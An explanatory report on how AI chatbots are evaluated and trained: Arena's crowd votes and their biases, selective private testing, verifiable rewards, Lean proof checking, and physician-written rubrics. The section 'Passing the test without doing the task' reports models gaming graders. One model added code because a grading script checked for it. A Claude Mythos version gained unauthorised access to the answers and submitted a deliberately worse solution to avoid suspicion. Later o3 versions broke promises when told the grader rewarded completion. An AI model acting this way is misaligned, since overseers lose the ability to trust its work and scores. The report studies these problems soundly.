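Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reported that visitors' questions were varied enough to separate good models from bad ones, and that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Developers train models on much of the internet, which may include the questions and answers of published tests, whereas Arena's visitors keep asking new questions and make the open-ended requests that multiple-choice exams leave out.

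The venture capital firm Felicis, an investor in Arena, called it "the reference point for how labs understand model performance", and a16z, another investor, linked it to making AI reliable enough for hospitals and courts. Both firms profit if customers believe these claims. Arena's votes record which answers visitors liked, and most visitors cannot tell whether a medical diagnosis is correct.

The site became LMArena and then, in 2026, Arena. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, which Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, attributes to its paid evaluation service. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena's customers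 include developers whose models it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that it has favoured anyone.

### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, the Berkeley group, then called LMSYS, tried to find out why small models such as GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which adds four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, the software calculates

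(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

An extra 20 tokens therefore matters little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the result is 0.02, but a lot between answers of 20 and 40, where it is 0.33. The software rescales these differences to make them comparable, then estimates the models' scores and the effects of style together. If long answers win more often whichever model wrote them, the software attributes those extra wins to length rather than to the models.

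Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. For two equally strong models, a length advantage of one standard deviation would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, or about 43 points. When the researchers left length out of the analysis, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French government-backed arena Compar:IA, points out that the two are hard to separate because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

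Style control changed some ranks considerably. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

The adjustment could also penalise useful answers. A worked explanation of a maths problem is longer than a bare result and often better, and LMSYS acknowledges that its method cannot measure how much of the preference for length is a preference for substance. The effects of style also vary by task, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that for this reason the company went back to unadjusted scores for its ranking of search assistants in August 2025.

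LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for emojis and for how positive an answer sounds. Neither version adjusts for how confident an answer sounds or for whether it agrees with the user. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had missed more errors in assertive answers, and Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement when a user made a dubious moral claim.

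### Do the votes track accuracy?

Direct tests of the votes give mixed results. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on AI search assistants and had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be below 60% or close to 80%. The researchers do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

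Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the voter chose an answer that invented a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. That rate of disagreement would be worse than chance if every vote had a winner, but not if the checkers could also call a tie. Surge competes with Arena for the same customers, so its figure needs independent confirmation.

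In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and experts compare deliberately flawed answers instead of analysing real votes. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

A ranking can still be more reliable than the votes behind it, because voters' independent mistakes largely cancel out. But if many voters prefer long answers, that preference remains in the ranking.

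In July 2026 Arena began checking claims directly. Its software extracts claims that it can check on the web, and several automatic verifiers assess each one. Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons and now offers a ranking based 25% on factual accuracy and 75% on votes. The company says that, at this weight, a model that often gets facts wrong has essentially no chance of coming first. The 25% weight is a judgement about how much accuracy should count. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* also warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful.

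*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a language model, GLM 5.2, to score Arena answers for accuracy. More capable models were more accurate on average, but most of the variation in accuracy was between answers from the same model. Someone who picks a highly ranked model will probably get fewer errors overall, but can't infer much from its rank about whether a particular answer is true.

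### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released its model Llama 4 Maverick and reported a high Arena ranking. A version labelled "Experimental" had come second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who tried the public version noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won the votes. Surge reports that when someone asked the experimental version what time it was, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not answer the question.

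LMArena then tested the public version. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, some of which had been available for months, according to All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*. Meta had described the experimental version in a chart as "optimized for conversationality". Despite its headline, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one correctly. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the winning answers for themselves.

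The drop in rank roughly indicates how far a developer can raise a score by tuning a model for voters. Meta may have changed more than the model's style, so the drop does not measure the effect of style alone.

### Choosing the best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and found 27 private Meta variants on the site in the period before Llama 4's release, or 43 including those that handled images. Google had 10 and the smaller company Reka had one. A developer could test several variants anonymously, release the one with the best score and never publish the others' results.

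This inflates scores even if the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants all have a true score of 1,300, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly what 1,200 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents would give. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 27 measured scores will, by luck alone, average about 1,320, which is 2.0 standard errors above the true score. The average overstatement is 6 points with two variants and 15 with ten.

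Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objects that a gap of this size is within the margin of error, but a developer who publishes only the higher score is taking advantage of that error.

Real variants also differ in how much people like them. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will on average measure 28 points above the mean, with 14 points due to luck and 14 to a real advantage with voters. New votes will gradually remove the luck, but the other 14 points will remain because the developer has found the variant that voters prefer. They may prefer it for its accuracy or for features such as emojis.

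Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about the size of the effect. One passage describing Singh and colleagues' simulation says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, while another says that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena replied that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assume, and estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The calculation for equally good variants gives about 14 points in that case, so Arena's figure is a reasonable estimate of the part due to luck.

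### Unequal data

Private tests also give developers more of the public's questions. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to testing three, their share of Arena's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The site also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%.

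To see what such data is worth, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures:

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-style questions | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the exam score fell slightly. The gain may include a real improvement in answering open-ended requests, which the exam would not detect. Arena objects that the experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an LLM judge, instead of Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, so the experiment doesn't show how many places the model would have gained in the public ranking.

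Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models appear in the ranking, and they disclose this. Arena also disputed the figure of 8.8% for open models in an early version of the paper, because the figure left out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download. The published version's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's own figure of 40.9%.

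### Replies and new rules

LMArena argued that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison was disappointed by this reply because it did not address the effect of letting a company test dozens of models and release only the winner. In a fuller response, LMArena said that any developer may test as many variants as the site can handle, that large companies test more because they build more, and that helping developers find their best model benefits everyone. It called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That is a fair defence if people prefer useful answers, but the experimental version of Maverick also suited people's preferences.

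LMArena has since changed some of its rules. In May 2025, it promised to publish a list of retired models (LMArena, 2025) because Singh and colleagues had found 205 that it had quietly stopped showing. It also began to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes. If the old votes still count, 2,000 new ones would reduce the 20-point error in the example to about 7.5 points.

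As of October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model if the two differ, a rule that covers what Meta did. Developers may still test multiple variants and receive the results privately, with no stated maximum. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every score permanently. It does reweight the votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias their scores, but this doesn't change who receives the questions.

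### What open questions add

The best reason to keep a ranking like this is that no fixed test can cover everything people ask. Arena's questions change with its visitors' needs. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and questions about mathematics and code also became more common. Visitors can also judge how a model handles follow-up questions and whether its answers miss the point, which a multiple-choice exam cannot measure.

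Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions asked on Chatbot Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, though Arena removes many repeats before it calculates scores. Arena's visitors include many developers, and one released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

In November 2025, the company added a ranking based on the 5.5% of questions that require the most expertise. These questions separate the models more sharply, but the person who asks a question still votes on the answers, and people often ask difficult medical or legal questions because they don't know the answer.

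## Proof checkers, tests and physicians: grading AI without popular approval

In some subjects, software rather than users can grade a chatbot's answers. A *verifiable reward* is a training signal from an automatic check of correctness, such as comparing a result with the known answer or running a program on test cases. Medical advice rarely allows such a check, so developers ask physicians to list what a good answer must contain, and a language model grades answers against those lists.

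### Training on answers that pass

Training with a verifiable reward uses a program instead of human votes to judge answers. The model writes several answers to a question, the program checks each one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the correct ones more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of its model R1. The company started with a model that had learned to predict text, and it skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate good answers. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A maths answer earned an accuracy reward if its final result matched the known one, and a program earned it by passing test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that kept the reasoning and the final answer in separately marked parts.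 DeepSeek did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving the format reward aside, the advantages are:

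| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success on a hard question therefore counts for much more than another success on an easy one. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

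During training, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps, although DeepSeek had not rewarded either directly.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these subjects because it had found that a model in long training can exploit the reward model's errors, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. But rewarding only correctness produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered accuracy, which the company accepted because the reasoning was easier to follow and people preferred it.

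### A proof too long to read

Unlike an answer key, a proof checker can certify a result that nobody knew before. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, every step of a proof must follow from the axioms or from earlier results by fixed rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). If someone wrote the sum as 2*mn* instead, Lean would reject the step, however persuasive the explanation around it.

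On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all.

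The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They gave four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
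- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Only the first of the four grounds rests on human judgement. Software cannot decide whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, and a mistake in that judgement would leave a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement is short enough for experts to read carefully, and software can check the other 17 million lines.

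A readable proof is not necessarily more reliable. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours.

Certification allowed mathematicians to be sure that the hypothesis was true well before they understood why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of AI. The version of November 22 was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 intermediate claims it did not prove outright.

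### What physicians put in a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, grades chatbots' replies in 5,000 health conversations. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful, as TechRound explains. An LLM judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each one. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the formula for a conversation:

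score = points for all criteria met / maximum possible positive points

A model's overall score is the average across conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose someone has had a cold for four days and asks how to take some leftover antibiotics. A friendly answer sympathises, suggests a dose and lists warning signs. A blunt answer explains that antibiotics won't help, advises against taking them and lists the same warning signs. With an invented rubric, the scores are:

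| Criterion | Points | Friendly answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that antibiotics do not work on colds | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Advises against taking leftover antibiotics | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that call for a doctor | +5 | Met | Met |
| Acknowledges that the user feels ill | +2 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests a dose of the leftover antibiotics | −8 | Met | Not met |
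| Total | | −1 | 18 |
| Score out of a possible 20 | | −0.05 | 0.90 |

If 60% of users preferred the friendly answer to the blunt one, a reward model trained on their votes would score it 0.41 points higher, and training on that score would make such answers more common. Training on the rubric would make them less common. The rubric also gives points for sympathy, but the physicians who write it decide how much sympathy counts relative to safety.

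The criteria can be wrong for patients elsewhere. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of the consultations for Japan. One criterion concerned the ingredients of a cough syrup, and it would have penalised an accurate answer if they had only replaced the drug's name with that of a Japanese product. For the criteria they modified, using the machine-translated originals changed 17.7% of the judge's verdicts, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded the same thing again. The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly the same, so a ranking can be stable even when many individual answers are misgraded.

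### How well the judge agrees with physicians

To test the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 decisions by physicians about whether answers met specific criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against these decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Physicians agreed with one another about as well. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that another judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 against the physicians' decisions, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

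Matching physicians is a modest achievement here, because the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians marking criteria at random at that rate would still agree about 65% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Better-written cases could therefore reduce disagreement, although these problems accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

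Different judges also make different errors, so a developer can raise or lower a model's score by changing only the judge. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation but stricter on the 34 shared criteria, so no fixed correction can make their scores comparable. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude gave answers to a set of *New England Journal of Medicine* cases an average score of 71%, while physicians gave the same answers 88%. But on emergency-room cases, Claude was the most lenient of the three commercial judges.

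### Rubrics as a reward

A rubric written to test a model can also train one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used much the same procedure as DeepSeek, with 16 answers to each question, but replaced the check against a known result with a rubric. Language models wrote the rubrics, of 7 to 20 items each, usually from a reference answer. The simplest reward was the weighted share of items an answer satisfied:

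reward = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *c* is 1 if the answer satisfies an item and 0 if not. The weight *w* was 1.0 for essential items, 0.9 for avoiding a common error, 0.7 for important items and 0.3 for optional ones. In the version that worked best overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, without fixed weights.

The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different signals and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had kept out of training:

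| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones if the model could see a good answer first. Expert knowledge still mattered, but an expert could provide one answer instead of writing a whole rubric.

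GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. Results on GPQA Diamond reduce this concern because it is a multiple-choice science exam with an answer key. Compared with training on a plain rating, rubric training produced relative gains of up to 7% on GPQA Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench. The difference may reflect the judge's scoring tendencies as well as the different subjects.

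Rubrics can also encourage long answers, because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. OpenAI's later test HealthBench Professional subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

### Written principles

Writing criteria for every question takes a lot of work, so developers also write general principles and have a language model apply them. Given a question and one or more answers, the model picks the answer that best follows the principles, or checks whether an answer breaks them. Anthropic used this method when it trained Claude Opus 4.7 to be less sycophantic about relationships. DeepSeek used written safety guidelines in a similar way. It collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under the guidelines, then trained a reward model to predict the labels.

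Principles can cover moral and personal questions that have no reference answers to check against. If a company publishes its principles, outsiders can see what it wants and object, which is much harder with a reward model's millions of parameters.

However, a principle such as "correct the user's mistakes" helps only if the judge knows enough to recognise the mistakes. In a similar test, Gunjal and colleagues used the same general list for every question, with items such as whether the response contained correct information. The list did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what those questions required and the errors people commonly make. General principles also conflict, and a judge told to value kindness may reward agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with some of their rubrics.

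### Passing the test without doing the task

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that recognises leap years and tests it on 2023 and 2024. A program that accepts any year divisible by four passes both tests but wrongly accepts 2100. A program that contains only the answers for 2023 and 2024 also passes. Both programs earn the full reward, so training makes the model more likely to write either one. Wen and colleagues found much the same problem on a larger scale in their programming experiment.

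More tests make this harder but do not help if the model can find the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example in which a model found a grading script among its files and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. The paper also cites an Anthropic report on a version of Claude Mythos that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

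Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training makes models more inclined to do whatever a grader rewards. Scores alone cannot show this, because a model with that inclination behaves exactly like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty. The researchers therefore took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They then gave the copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

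| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, though the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original.

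The promise task forced a choice that may be rare in practice, and the versions tested lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives models before release. Still, the result weakens the case for simply replacing human approval with automatic checks, because a chatbot trained on checks may learn to satisfy the checker, just as one trained on votes may learn to please users.

### Scores that reward guessing

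Grading a model against even a perfect answer key can damage its calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It gets 60 right and none wrong if it admits what it doesn't know, but about 70 right and 30 wrong if it guesses. Guessing therefore ranks it higher on accuracy, even though its users receive about 30 false answers with no warning. DeepSeek's accuracy reward also encouraged guessing, since a model could not earn the reward by admitting ignorance.

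Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold in each question and using it to set the penalty for a wrong answer. With a threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 75%, each error loses 3 points, so the guesser scores 70 − 90 = −20 while the cautious model still scores 60. HealthBench's negative points work similarly, but only for errors that physicians anticipated.

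### Experts who are wrong or disagree

The quality of an answer key depends on who wrote it. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. They asked for numerical answers wherever possible to avoid needing an LLM judge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50, for an average of under $3 each.

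At first its score was lower. When the team reviewed the answers it had marked wrong, the experts found subtle errors in several of their own solutions, and the model's answers were correct. Training on the original key would have penalised the model for those correct answers. This kind of review would also miss any error that the expert and the model shared.

In other fields, experts often disagree about which answer is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Initially, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. The comparison was between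 researchers in different discussion pairs, so the rise did not come simply from researchers giving in to their partners.

The final test contains 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five, and estimated human agreement on these is 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Because there are so few comparisons, each model's result has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so even the best one was barely distinguishable from guessing. Including only comparisons with large score differences makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the proposals that divide experts, for which a developer might most want help. No one carried out the proposed research to see whether the preferred ideas worked better.

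### Questions without a checker

Software can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where researchers must find a good question before they can calculate anything. They report, from experience rather than measurement, that when AI agents are asked to propose new problems, the agents concentrate on details that people find uninteresting. Baig and colleagues give examples of work in AI safety that is hard to check, such as forecasting the risks of future systems, or deciding whether a model is being deceptive, which depends on what it believes and intends.

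Many everyday questions, such as how much a person owes an estranged parent, also have no answer key. Others, such as whether a career change will work out, have answers that come too late to train on. Google's raters and Community Notes contributors face a related problem with breaking news, when the evidence needed to settle a claim is not yet public.

Developers therefore combine several signals. DeepSeek used its checks for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general questions. It added the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit their errors. The helpfulness preferences came from an earlier DeepSeek model rather than from people. That model judged each pair of answers four times in varied order, and DeepSeek kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length. These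 steps reduced biases related to answer order and length, which also affect human voters.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that used answer checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination gave better results than either method alone. Other researchers use rubrics to penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that reaches the right answer, which a simple check would accept.

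OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the company uses expert judgement in medicine. By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and other criteria. A separate panel compared GPT-5.5 Instant's answers with physicians' answers written without AI, and rated the model's higher. These comparisons are still preference data, but they come from people who can recognise a dangerous dose. OpenAI does not say there how much physicians' judgements count in training compared with ordinary users' ratings.

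Developers also still use ordinary preferences, as Meta does in training its AI characters. How a developer combines the signals matters as much as which ones it chooses. Suppose a correct but dull answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for appeal, while a charming wrong answer scores 0 and 0.9. If appeal counts double, the wrong answer wins by 1.8 to 1.4. If appeal counts only among answers that have passed the check, the wrong answer scores nothing, and people's preferences are used to pick the clearest correct answer. That rule cannot protect users who ask about a quarrel with their partner, because there is no reliable check for such answers.
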